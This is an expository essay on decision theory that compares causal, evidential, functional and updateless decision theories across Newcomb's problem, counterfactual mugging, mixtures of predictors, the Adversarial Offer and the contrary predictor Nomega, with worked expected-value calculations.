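# Choosing when a predictor is known to exist, and choosing when any predictor might

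## Predictors, policies and what an agent may know about them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be certain what its options will lead to. The usual method is to multiply the value (utility) of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, then add up the products. The agent should take the option with the highest sum, which is called its expected utility. This settles most choices, but not those involving a predictor, meaning an agent or mechanism that forecasts what the chooser will decide and makes the payoff depend on the forecast. The choice is then correlated with a payoff that it does not cause, and theorists disagree about whether that correlation should count in the decision.

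Decision theorists have disagreed for more than fifty years, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) describes a lively debate that has produced no consensus. Much of that debate concerns an agent that knows which predictor it faces. A different difficulty arises when the agent must choose how it will behave before it knows which predictors, if any, exist, because behaviour that earns money from one predictor may lose money to another.

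### Two standard problems

In Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, an agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice and gone away. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing, and otherwise left it empty. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), 99 per cent of her past forecasts were right.

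Writers on the subject usually call a trustworthy and highly accurate predictor Omega. Omega need not be supernatural. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who introduced Newcomb's problem into the literature in 1969, later suggested imagining a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brain states to test a theory of human psychology. Omega makes its prediction before the agent chooses, and no influence travels backwards in time.

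The second problem comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails.

Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. Omega is completely honest, the agent will never see it again, and there is no parallel branch of reality, of any size worth caring about, in which the coin came up heads. Handing over the money therefore costs $100 and brings nothing back. Seen from before the toss, the same behaviour looks excellent:

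0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

An agent that refuses can expect $0. The agent in the problem gets no advance warning, but Nesov points out that someone with warning could make sure they pay by signing a contract with a third party that costs them $1,000 if they refuse Omega.

### Acts and policies, priors and updates

An act is one thing done on one occasion, such as handing Omega $100. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it might meet. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) defines it as a map from observations to actions. Omega's payment after heads depends on the part of the policy that covers tails, so an agent that considers only its current act leaves that payment out of its calculation.

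An agent that chooses acts one at a time can go wrong even when it evaluates each act sensibly. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an example. An experimenter tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have said after the other result, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. If the agent thinks its simulated counterpart is more than two-thirds likely to say "$10", it expects to earn more by saying "$10" too. An agent that compares whole policies has four to choose from. Two give mismatched answers and earn nothing, one earns $10 and one earns $20, so it picks the $20 policy without having to guess what its counterpart would say.

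The other distinction is between an agent's prior probabilities, which it holds before making an observation, and its updated probabilities, which it holds afterwards. Before the toss, tails has probability one half. After Omega truthfully reports tails, tails has probability 1 and heads has probability 0, so the $10,000 no longer contributes to the expected payoff. Decision theorists call an agent updateful if it evaluates its choices by updated probabilities, and updateless if it keeps using the prior ones.

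Both changes are needed to make an agent pay. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that an agent which selects a policy but still conditions on what it has seen will generally behave just like one that selects an act. In the mugging, such an agent would be certain that the coin had landed tails, so it would compare the policies of paying and refusing only in that case, and refuse.

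### Four decision theories

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. If D is the decision, U the utility and o whatever the agent has observed, a CDT agent picks the d that maximises E(U | do(D = d), o). The "do" stands for an intervention, which sets the act from outside and leaves unchanged everything the act does not cause. In Newcomb's problem, the intervention leaves the contents of the box unchanged. If the agent gives probability p to the box being full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So a CDT agent takes both boxes. It also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, where the only effect of paying is the loss of $100.

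Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected value when the act is treated as evidence about the world. This expected value is E(U | D = d, o), with ordinary conditioning in place of the intervention. One-boxing is strong evidence of a full box, and is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An EDT agent therefore one-boxes. In the mugging it refuses to pay, because it has already observed tails and no act of its own could be evidence that the coin landed heads.

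An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is computed, including inside a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Anyone who imagines one calculator giving a different answer to a sum must imagine the other giving that answer too. Likewise, when an FDT agent considers two-boxing, it imagines a predictor who foresaw two-boxing. It therefore calculates the same expected payoffs as the EDT agent, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, and takes one box.

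In MacDermott and colleagues' notation, FDT maximises E(U | do(D̃ = d̃)), where D̃ is the rule the agent decides by. This formula omits the observation o, so on this reading an FDT agent pays Omega. That fits Yudkowsky and Soares's aim for the theory, that agents should act as they would ideally have precommitted to act. An acknowledged gap in the theory is that, while causal links can be worked out from observation and experiment, no one has a comparable method for finding which parts of the world depend on a decision procedure.

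An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) follows the policy with the highest expected value under its prior, whatever it has observed since. The idea goes back to *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), which treats the world as a program that calls the agent's decision algorithm at certain points. In Dai's version of the mugging, one branch of the program calls the algorithm directly and takes $100 if the answer is "give". The other branch calls Omega's prediction of the algorithm and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give". The agent gives each branch a weight of one half and never deletes the one it turns out not to be in, so it pays the $100. It also one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, as FDT does.

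FDT and UDT thus agree on both problems. They differ in how they trace the consequences of a choice, with Dai's approach closer to EDT's conditioning and FDT's closer to CDT's interventions. MacDermott and colleagues add that neither theory is defined precisely enough for an exact comparison.

The refusals by CDT and EDT agents depend on how Nesov posed the problem. A CDT agent asked to commit before Omega scans it will agree, because its commitment will then affect Omega's model of it. After the scan it refuses, even if it does not yet know how the coin landed. An EDT agent will normally agree at any time until it learns the result. *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that an agent can also have an ordinary, updateful reason to pay if it suspects it may be the copy inside Omega's simulation.

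None of this shows which theory is correct. CDT's defenders can say that Newcomb's predictor merely rewards irrational people, which raises the question of what makes a decision problem fair. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends two-boxing by starting from the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a liking for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Nearly everyone agrees that the agent may as well smoke. The paper then changes this problem into Newcomb's in steps. First the lesion affects the agent's decision rule instead of its desires, then a predictor makes one identical forecast for all participants, and finally it makes an individual forecast for each. Anyone who smokes at the start and one-boxes at the end has to say at which step the verdict changes. An FDT agent can answer that it changes once an accurate model of the agent computes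 its decision, which a lesion does not do. But this answer makes FDT's verdict depend on how the predictor makes its forecasts, and the paper argues that in the concrete case it constructs, FDT agents have no better claim to the million than CDT agents.

### What a predictor forecasts

Newcomb's predictor and Nesov's Omega forecast different kinds of fact, a distinction the decision theorist Stuart Armstrong drew in 2026. A straight predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do, and its forecast does not visibly change the agent's situation. Newcomb's predictor is a straight predictor. She fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and the agent sees the same closed box either way. Her forecast only lets her move before the agent does, so the result would be much the same if the agent announced its choice first and she then filled the box or left it empty to match.

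A counterfactual predictor forecasts what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. In Nesov's problem, if the coin lands heads, Omega decides whether to pay the agent $10,000 by predicting what the agent would have done if the coin had landed tails.

A variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows why some predictors have to work like this. The predictor puts in the million if she expects the agent to take one box, and the agent can see whether she did. An agent with the rule "take one box only if the million is missing" makes every forecast false. If she expects one-boxing, she fills the box and the agent takes both; if she expects two-boxing, she leaves it empty and the agent takes one. The usual fix is to have her forecast what the agent would do if it saw the million. The agent's rule determines this even if the agent only ever sees an empty box. MacDermott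 and colleagues state the general principle that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule and not on the decision it ends up making.

The situation the predictor imagines may actually occur. If she correctly predicts that an agent would take one box on seeing the million, the agent will see the million and take one box. If she correctly predicts that it would take both, she leaves the second box empty, so the agent never faces the situation she imagined.

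Armstrong compares a counterfactual predictor to a second player in a game, who responds to the agent's whole strategy. Players often accept a loss in one line of play to gain in others, and an agent that pays Omega after tails does the same. The comparison also shows a difficulty, because a good strategy against one opponent may be a poor one against another.

### Knowing the predictor, and not yet knowing it

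Problems of this kind normally assume that the agent has full information. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) states explicitly that the agent in Newcomb's problem knows every aspect of the scenario. The agent knows that this predictor exists, what she rewards and how often she is right. It can still be unsure what is in the box, and decision theories still disagree about what it should do, but the calculation each theory requires is well defined.

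An agent that must fix its policy before it observes any predictor needs a prior over predictors, meaning the probabilities it gives to the existence of different predictors. If the prior includes only Omega, its exact value hardly matters. Let q be the probability that the agent will find itself in Nesov's game. A policy of paying is worth q × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so paying is better for any q above zero. Paying is no longer guaranteed to be better if the prior also includes a contrary predictor, one that rewards agents that would refuse.

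With a straight predictor the agent can often put the question off. An EDT or FDT agent that has never thought about Newcomb's problem can arrive, read the rules, take one box and find the million 99 times in 100. The choice it makes in full knowledge of the set-up is the very thing the predictor forecast. (A CDT agent is worse placed. It would gladly have bound itself to one-boxing before the forecast, and on arrival it sees no reason to.)

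Waiting does not work with a counterfactual predictor, which may judge what the agent would have done before it had heard of that predictor. A reply to Nesov's post notes that such a predictor might try to work out either what the agent would do if it knew about the predictor or what it would do if it didn't. An agent can adapt to a predictor that models it as informed, because the modelled agent takes the predictor's rewards into account. If the predictor models it as uninformed, nothing the agent learns later can change how it would have behaved in ignorance. Some of these predictors may reward or punish the agent without ever revealing that they exist.

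UDT is meant for agents in this position because it has them act on the policy they would have chosen in advance. They can work out that policy when the situation arrives, without having planned ahead, but they need a prior that covers the situation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a strict version of this condition, saying that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might come up.

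How far back the agent should go is therefore part of the problem, since different stopping points give different answers. Nesov's figure of $4,950 assumes that the agent sets aside what it knows about the coin but keeps what it knows about Omega.

| What the agent treats as known | Expected value of paying | Expected value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Omega exists, and the coin landed tails | −$100 | $0 |
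| Omega exists; the result of the toss is open | $4,950 | $0 |
| Neither | Depends on every predictor in the prior | Depends on every predictor in the prior |

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* presented the difficulty as a dilemma. If the agent uses what it knows now, paying only loses money. If it uses a prior from before it had heard of Omega, it is hard to see why such outdated beliefs should determine the choice. The middle row avoids both problems, but only by updating on Omega's existence and not on the coin, and the definition of UDT does not by itself justify treating the two facts differently.

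## Choosing when the predictor is known

An agent that knows how often its predictor is right can calculate what to do about it. In Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability of a correct forecast, and suppose it is the same for people who take one box as for people who take two. The expected values, conditional on each choice, are then:

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000

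One-boxing has the higher expected value when 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly better than chance. If she is right 60 per cent of the time, one-boxing is worth $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000. The threshold rises as the prizes get closer in size. If the opaque box held only ten times as much as the transparent one, p would have to exceed 0.55.

Nozick presumed that with a 60 per cent predictor everyone would take both boxes. *When to take one box, when to take two* disputes this, and also argues that a predictor could beat the threshold without exotic technology. It could sort participants into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and look up what earlier members of each category did. Groups of people differ at least a little in almost everything, so they probably also differ in which boxes they take.

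### A known mixture of predictors

Now suppose the agent knows how common several kinds of predictor are, but not which kind it has met. With probability q it faces a perfect predictor of the usual sort. With probability r it faces a perfect contrary predictor, who puts the million in the box when she expects two-boxing. Otherwise nobody is predicting, and the box is full with some probability f that has nothing to do with the choice. Writing s for 1 − q − r, the expected values are:

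One-boxing: (q + s × f) × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: $1,000 + (r + s × f) × $1,000,000

The f term appears in both lines, so it cancels. The advantage of one-boxing is (q − r) × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so one-boxing is better exactly when q − r > 0.001.

| Usual predictor (q) | Contrary predictor (r) | Expected gain from one-boxing instead of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0 | $9,000 |
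| 0.01 | 0.0095 | −$500 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −$1,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | $299,000 |

As the top row shows, a one-boxer gives up $1,000 every time and gets nothing in return when nobody is predicting. A one in a hundred chance of meeting the usual predictor is enough to give one-boxing a net expected gain of $9,000. But if contrary predictors are 95 per cent as common as the usual kind, one-boxing loses money on average. Only the difference between q and r matters, so in the row where both are 0.3, the agent does best to take both boxes, even though it meets a perfect predictor more often than not.

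The threshold for a single fallible predictor is a special case of this rule. For the agent, a predictor who is right with probability p is equivalent to one who is perfect with probability p and contrary with probability 1 − p. Substituting these probabilities gives 2p − 1 > 0.001, or p > 0.5005 again.

The rule assumes that the agent's choice is not evidence about which kind of predictor the agent has met. It also requires values for q and r, and an agent without them would have to use another criterion, such as comparing worst cases.

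### When an accuracy figure applies to the agent

Both calculations depend only on the gap, which is the probability that the box is full if the agent takes one box, minus the probability that it is full if the agent takes two. Taking one box has the higher expected value only if the gap is larger than 0.001, the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger.

A predictor can have an excellent record and a gap of zero. Suppose 99 of every 100 participants take both boxes, and the predictor predicts that everyone will. She is right 99 per cent of the time, but no one-boxer ever finds the million. The philosopher Isaac Levi noticed in 1975 that "highly accurate" could describe such a predictor, which is why the derivation above required the same accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers.

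Even that requirement is not quite enough, because the agent may know something about itself that makes the predictor's general accuracy irrelevant. *When to take one box, when to take two* discusses a story in which an oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99 per cent of the time, interviews a contestant and asks only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and her classmates scoff at people who take one box, so she can work out that Cassandra expects her to take two and has left the opaque box empty. Taking one box would then earn her nothing. The 99 per cent figure applies to her only if nothing she knows alters the probability that the forecast is right, given what she chooses.

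An agent's own plans can also make this condition fail. Suppose half of all participants use a random device that has them take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half use one that has them do so with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart and forecasts each group's likelier choice will be right 80 per cent of the time. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can infer that the box is full whatever result the device gives. She should then take both boxes, and EDT and CDT agree on this.

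Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, expresses the point as a formula. In his version, Omega has all the agent's information and more, estimates the probability that the agent will one-box, and fills the box with that probability. Let a be the agent's own estimate that it will one-box, and v the variance it expects in Omega's estimate. The gap is v / (a(1 − a)), and the agent's conditional expectations favour one-boxing when this is at least 0.001. An agent that thinks itself equally likely to do either needs v to be at least 0.00025. This condition is met, for example, if the agent expects Omega's estimate to be either about 51.6 per cent or about 48.4 per cent, with equal chances. If Omega knows nothing about the agent beyond what the agent knows, v is zero and the expectations favour two-boxing, however well Omega predicts other people.

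### Why CDT does not follow the rule

Once the predictor has filled the boxes, a CDT agent ignores the gap and values two-boxing at exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing, even if q is 1.

There may be an exception when the predictor works by simulation. *When to take one box, when to take two* argues that nearly perfect accuracy would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts, and that on some views of consciousness the simulation would be a conscious being that could not tell it was a simulation. A CDT agent that might be the simulation has a causal reason to one-box, because if it is the simulation, its choice determines whether the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the box. If it wants the real participant to get the money, it should take one box when it thinks the chance that it is the simulation is greater than 1 in 1,001, since one-boxing gains the participant $1,000,000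 if it is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is not.

Without simulations, a CDT agent's choice depends on when it learns about the predictor. As in counterfactual mugging, it will commit in advance if the predictor has not yet examined it and would notice the commitment. Against a perfect predictor, it would pay up to $999,000 to bind itself to one-boxing. Against the mixture of predictors, a commitment is worth (q − r) × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is the rule from the table. CDT therefore follows that rule if it learns about the predictor before the examination, but takes both boxes if it learns afterward.

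The commitment covers only later predictions. Suppose one predictor examined the agent on Monday, another will examine it on Friday, and the agent learns about both on Wednesday. On Wednesday it will commit to taking one box in the Friday predictor's game. It will not do the same for the Monday predictor's game, because nothing it does now can change a forecast based on Monday's examination, and taking one box there would cost it $1,000. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself at will therefore one-boxes or two-boxes depending on when it was examined, even if the two predictors are otherwise identical.

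Most decision theorists do not regard this change of mind as a serious fault. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) observe in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that EDT has a similar one. If both boxes are transparent, an EDT agent would pay beforehand to commit itself to one-boxing, but takes both boxes once it has seen what is in them. In each case, an event separates the two verdicts. The CDT agent loses its influence over the contents at the examination, and the EDT agent's choice stops being evidence about the contents once the agent sees them.

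### Making a CDT agent lose money

The usual complaint against CDT is that its followers leave Newcomb's problem with less money. Causalists reply that two-boxers did as well as they could with the boxes they were given. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees, holding that even when both boxes are transparent, taking both is rational, although nearly everyone who irrationally takes one leaves with a million. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case to which this reply would not apply, in which a CDT agent pays to take part when it could have declined at no cost.

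In the case called Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both know that her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. Whichever box the buyer takes, it holds money with probability 0.25, so the expected result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and an EDT agent therefore declines.

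A CDT agent instead works from its present beliefs about what the seller did. Let x₁ and x₂ be its probabilities that she predicted a purchase of box 1 or box 2, and x₀ its probability that she predicted no purchase. Box 1 holds money with probability x₀ + x₂, and box 2 with probability x₀ + x₁. The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two sums add up to 1 + x₀, and at least one of them is at least one half. CDT expects a gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box, so the agent buys it. After paying, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty and worth only $0.75.

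In an extended version the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday, but on Monday she lets the buyer pay $0.20 to cancel the offer. A buyer who follows CDT foresees that it would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20. It could have kept all its money by declining both the cancellation and the boxes. The prediction was already fixed on Sunday, so, unlike in Newcomb's problem, nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to justify a change of view.

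The seller needs very little accuracy, which weakens a possible causalist reply that nobody could predict a CDT agent well enough to play this trick. If she is right with probability one half plus ε about which box the agent buys, she can profit by replacing the $3 with any sum between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 55 per cent accuracy, that range is $2 to about $2.22. Most people are at least that predictable. By October 2020, one online rock-paper-scissors program had reportedly won 61 per cent more rounds than it lost, out of about 2.2 million. Anyone who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

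A buyer does better by choosing a box with a coin toss that the seller cannot predict, since it then finds the $3 half the time and gains $0.50 on average. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin to choosing outright, so an agent that obeys CDT can still be exploited. The seller can also change the terms, for instance by emptying both boxes if she sees the buyer randomise.

Another way out is to amend CDT, for example by having the agent follow whatever policy it would have bound itself to before its first decision. This saves the $0.20 on Monday, but when Tuesday's offer stands alone, the agent has no earlier decision and loses as before. The amendment also lets a trivial earlier decision change what the agent does later. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, is examined by a predictor on Friday and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. The amended theory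 has it take one box, because it would have bound itself to do so on Thursday, but without the peppermint decision it might take both.

A more promising amendment gives the buyer several probability distributions instead of one, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is. If the buyer judges each option by the distribution that is worst for that option, it buys neither box, and it still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This preserves two-boxing but gives up the single probability distribution that CDT normally starts from. A causalist can also accept the loss and argue that each purchase was reasonable given the buyer's beliefs at the time. That is harder to defend here than in Newcomb's problem, because the buyer could have kept its dollar and so cannot complain that the seller favours irrational people.

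### Testing for a predictor

So far the agent has known what it was facing. In 2026 Armstrong proposed a four-step method for it to find out, which he calls pragmatic FDT. The agent begins as a CDT agent and departs from CDT only when it can find a usable link between its decision process and something else in the world.

1. Work out which act CDT recommends and what its expected utility is. This is the default.
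2. Look for processes elsewhere that probably compute the same thing as the agent's own decision process, possibly under different labels.
3. For each such link, find the policy that would be best if the other process followed it too. Weight the result by the probability that the link is real, and for the remaining probability assume that the world takes no notice.
4. Adopt the best of these policies if it beats the default. Otherwise do what CDT recommends.

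An agent that expects an empty box unless Omega is simulating it will take both boxes by default, for $1,000. If it gives probability c to the simulation, one-boxing is worth c × $1,000,000, so it switches when c exceeds 0.001. This is the q − r rule with no contrary predictors. Armstrong's steps need a default that does not already count on a favourable forecast. An agent that was already sure of a full box would value the default at $1,001,000, and no link could make one-boxing look better.

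He uses ordinary tests for a link. An exact copy of the agent, or a faithful simulation, hardly needs checking. The same code on two machines computes the same function unless there is a hardware fault or a timing problem. Two sorting programs give the same output even if they work differently inside. Two negotiators from the same culture may be alike only in how they respond to a low offer, and that can be enough if the decision is about a low offer. When the agent cannot see inside a process, it can feed the process many inputs and look for one on which the two disagree.

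If someone claims to be a predictor, Armstrong would check her record and run randomised trials, in case she is relying on a superficial correlation. Suppose experimenters choose participants at random and pay them enough to take one box. A predictor who follows people's decisions will forecast these choices correctly, while one who reads a gene will get many of them wrong. A record alone cannot show which kind of predictor she is, and a weak record may not even show that she predicts better than chance. It would take about four million forecasts to distinguish an accuracy of 0.5005 from chance at the usual level of statistical confidence.

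Armstrong then applies the procedure to a series of predictors:

- **Nationality.** Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor looks only at nationality. The agent cannot change its nationality by choosing, so it takes both boxes.
- **A gene.** The predictor reads a gene that goes with two-boxing 99.9 per cent of the time. The agent has no test that would show the gene changing with its decision, so again it takes both, and hopes it has the right gene.
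- **A shrewd human.** She has a good sense of who will do what, and her forecast does depend somewhat on how the agent thinks. The agent would like her to expect one-boxing, but it usually cannot get that across, so it usually takes both boxes and she usually foresees it.
- **A simulator.** Omega runs the agent's own decision process. The link is plain, and the agent takes one box.

A still more capable agent might be able to tell whether it was inside the simulation. It would then take one box if simulated and two if real, and collect $1,001,000. (Armstrong also has the agent ignore any link that someone is using to extort it.)

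### The discontinuity objection

Armstrong designed the series to answer the philosopher William MacAskill, who points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that most ways of predicting a person do not involve running that person's algorithm. The predictor may know only the person's nationality or past behaviour, or she may have painted the transparent box the person's favourite colour. FDT would then presumably treat the forecast as a mere correlation and take both boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the reason for FDT, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

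MacAskill's discontinuity objection starts with a physical process, such as a lesion, that makes people inclined to one-box and also leads to money in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes in this case. In the next version, the lesion works through another agent, who looks at it and fills the box if it will make the participant one-box. This agent barely understands what it is doing at first, but gradually becomes more sophisticated until it is a full predictor. At some point FDT has to switch to recommending one box, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change should reverse what it is rational to do.

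*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that the observer's sophistication is irrelevant. For FDT, the relevant question is whether the forecast depends on the same function as the decision, and an observer who merely looks at a lesion creates no such dependence. This corrects the example but does not remove the difficulty, because one can also imagine a series of predictors whose methods come closer and closer to the agent's own reasoning.

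Armstrong accepts that the verdict switches, and adds that it can switch more than once. At the bottom of his series, the agent takes two boxes. It takes one when it meets the simulator, and two again if it can detect the simulation. He thinks each switch is correct because it comes where a usable link appears or changes.

A switch is not in itself a defect. EDT also switches, at a predictor accuracy of 0.5005, and nobody objects because the two options are worth the same at that point. FDT's switch looks worse because the values of the options jump. With a 99 per cent predictor, one-boxing is worth $1,000 less than two-boxing if the forecast is merely correlated with the choice, and $979,000 more if the forecast depends on the agent's algorithm. Armstrong's third step removes much of this difference between EDT and FDT. As evidence for the link builds up, c gradually rises and so does the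 value of one-boxing, until the two options are worth the same and the agent switches.

This works only if c is the probability of something that is objectively true or false, and MacAskill doubts that it is. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of a number exactly when ours does not. He argues that whether it runs the same algorithm as ours depends on what the sign means to its users, so there is no objective answer. Armstrong counts the calculators as equivalent because anyone can write down the relabelling that turns one's output into the other's, but he does not try to give an objective answer. MacAskill also worries that, with enough freedom to relabel, an agent's algorithm might match some part of the American economy. Armstrong responds that a link counts only if the agent can understand it and gain by using it, and nobody has proposed such a link.

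The remaining disagreement is over correlations that the agent cannot influence, and the gene tests this better than nationality does. An agent that knows its own nationality, and knows that the predictor looks at nothing else, can work out what is in the box, so even EDT takes both. An agent that does not know whether it carries the gene cannot do this. If it also cannot infer anything about the gene from its inclinations, a 99.9 per cent correlation makes the gap 0.998, so EDT takes one box while pragmatic FDT takes two. Like CDT, pragmatic FDT can sometimes lose money to Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller. If her 75 per cent accuracy comes from a habit that the buyer has not noticed, the buyer will find no link, fall back on CDT and pay $1 for a box that is probably empty.

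## A second possible predictor that rewards the opposite policy

Armstrong's method begins when someone appears and claims to be a predictor. A UDT agent has a harder task when Omega asks it for $100, because its prior may contain predictors that never appear. A LessWrong contributor has argued that one such predictor is enough to make a UDT agent keep its money.

### Nomega

Nomega is a contrary predictor that asks the agent for nothing and offers it no choice. It predicts whether the agent would pay if Omega reported tails and asked for $100. Nomega gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would refuse and nothing if the agent would pay. Suppose the agent's prior gives Omega and Nomega a probability of one half each.

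| Possibility | Prior probability | Policy of paying Omega | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega exists, coin lands heads | 0.25 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Omega exists, coin lands tails | 0.25 | −$100 | $0 |
| Nomega exists | 0.5 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Expected value | | $2,475 | $5,000 |

With this prior, refusing is worth about twice as much as paying, so a UDT agent refuses. This is consistent with UDT, which only requires following the policy with the highest expected value under the agent's prior. Adding a chance that neither predictor exists would not change which policy is better, because both would earn nothing in that case.

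Other priors give other answers. If a is the prior probability of Omega and b that of Nomega, the expected values are:

Paying: a × $4,950

Refusing: b × $10,000

Paying is better only if a/b is greater than 10,000/4,950, so Omega must be more than about 2.02 times as probable as Nomega. Equivalently, if exactly one of them exists, the probability that it is Nomega must be below about 33 per cent.

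Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters here, whereas in Newcomb's problem the difference between them mattered, because a policy of paying Omega costs nothing unless Omega appears. If each predictor has a probability of one in a billion, neither policy is worth more than about a thousandth of a cent, but UDT still ranks refusing above paying.

The figure of 2.02 depends on how the argument describes Nomega. Omega pays only when its coin lands heads, while this Nomega pays every time. If Nomega also tossed a coin and paid only after heads, the threshold would fall to 1.01. If it paid every time but gave only $1,000, the agent should pay Omega even if Nomega were nearly five times as probable as Omega. An agent that has met neither predictor has no more evidence about Nomega's prize than about whether Nomega exists.

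The right policy is disputed only when the agent isn't told the probabilities. In another version, the agent has a magic box labelled with a number p. When the agent opens the box, Nomega comes out with probability p, and otherwise Omega comes out and tosses its coin. If the agent can commit to a policy before opening the box, it should commit to paying if p is below about 33 per cent and to refusing if p is higher.

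### Why meeting Omega does not settle the matter

One could object that the agent's decision should reflect the fact that Omega is standing in front of it and Nomega is not. An updateful agent would take this into account. A UDT agent keeps its prior, but it often behaves just as if it had updated, and one might expect it to do so here.

Suppose an agent will see a red button, a green button and a sign offering $5 for pressing one of them. Its prior gives a 75 per cent chance that the sign will name the red button and a 25 per cent chance that it will name the green one. If the sign names green, the agent presses green, even though it still gives three times as much weight to the worlds where the sign names red. Its response to a green sign has no effect in those worlds, so they make no difference to which button it should press.

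The "red" worlds would matter to the decision if somebody in them paid the agent according to what it would do on seeing the "green" sign. Nomega pays the agent in this way. Its payment depends on what the agent would do if Omega reported tails and asked for money, and Omega's payment after heads depends on the same part of the agent's policy. The agent cannot adopt one policy for Omega and another for Nomega, because Nomega never asks it to do anything.

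A defender of paying also can't say that Nomega stopped mattering once the agent learned it lives in a world with Omega. By the same reasoning, heads stopped mattering once the agent learned that the coin had landed tails, and the agent should still keep its $100.

### Keeping one fact and setting aside another

The recommendation therefore depends on which of its two discoveries the agent treats as known.

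| What the agent treats as known | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega exists, and the coin landed tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| Omega exists; the coin is open | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| Neither; Omega and Nomega are equally probable | $2,475 | $5,000 | Refuse |

An agent could also use its knowledge of the coin but set aside its knowledge of which predictor exists. It would then know that if Omega exists the coin landed tails, but not whether the predictor is Omega or Nomega. With equal priors, paying has an expected value of −$50 and refusing has an expected value of $5,000. Of the four ways to use or set aside these two pieces of knowledge, only one favours paying, and it requires the agent to use its knowledge that Omega exists while disregarding what Omega told it about the coin.

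In Nesov's problem the agent is never in that position, because it learns about Omega and the coin in the same conversation. Nesov agrees that the state of knowledge is a construction, and that UDT gives no reason to set aside the coin in particular, since UDT tries to set aside everything and settle on one policy for all eventualities. He defends keeping Omega and setting aside the coin on the grounds that this gives the agent a problem it can solve. An agent that notices this can commit to paying in that problem, and to refusing Omega in any situation where it knows that Nomega is at work.

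This explains how an agent can calculate an answer. But the agent might find several solvable problems by setting aside different facts, and it still needs a reason to act on the answer to this one.

### Excluding Nomega by stipulation

Nesov's main reason is that a thought experiment stipulates which predictors exist. If a critic may add Nomega, somebody else may add a predictor that pays $50,000 to agents who would hand over the $100. Others could add predictors that reward cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, or that punish it. With enough freedom to invent them, anyone can get any answer to any problem from an agent that cares about what happens in other possible worlds. Nesov concludes that nobody can calculate the value of a policy unless the description of the problem rules these extra predictors out. (He has also suggested that unspecified predictors would almost certainly cancel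 one another out.)

Every decision theory needs some stipulation of this kind. The usual analysis of Newcomb's problem ignores the possibility that a refrigerator will fall from the sky and crush the boxes, even though a CDT or EDT agent that expected this would behave differently. One participant in the debate suggested that the equivalent for UDT is a funding agency that will pay for the experiment only if the results are politically acceptable, where the subjects know this and adjust their behavior. Such an agency could exist, but a study of the experiment would ordinarily leave it out.

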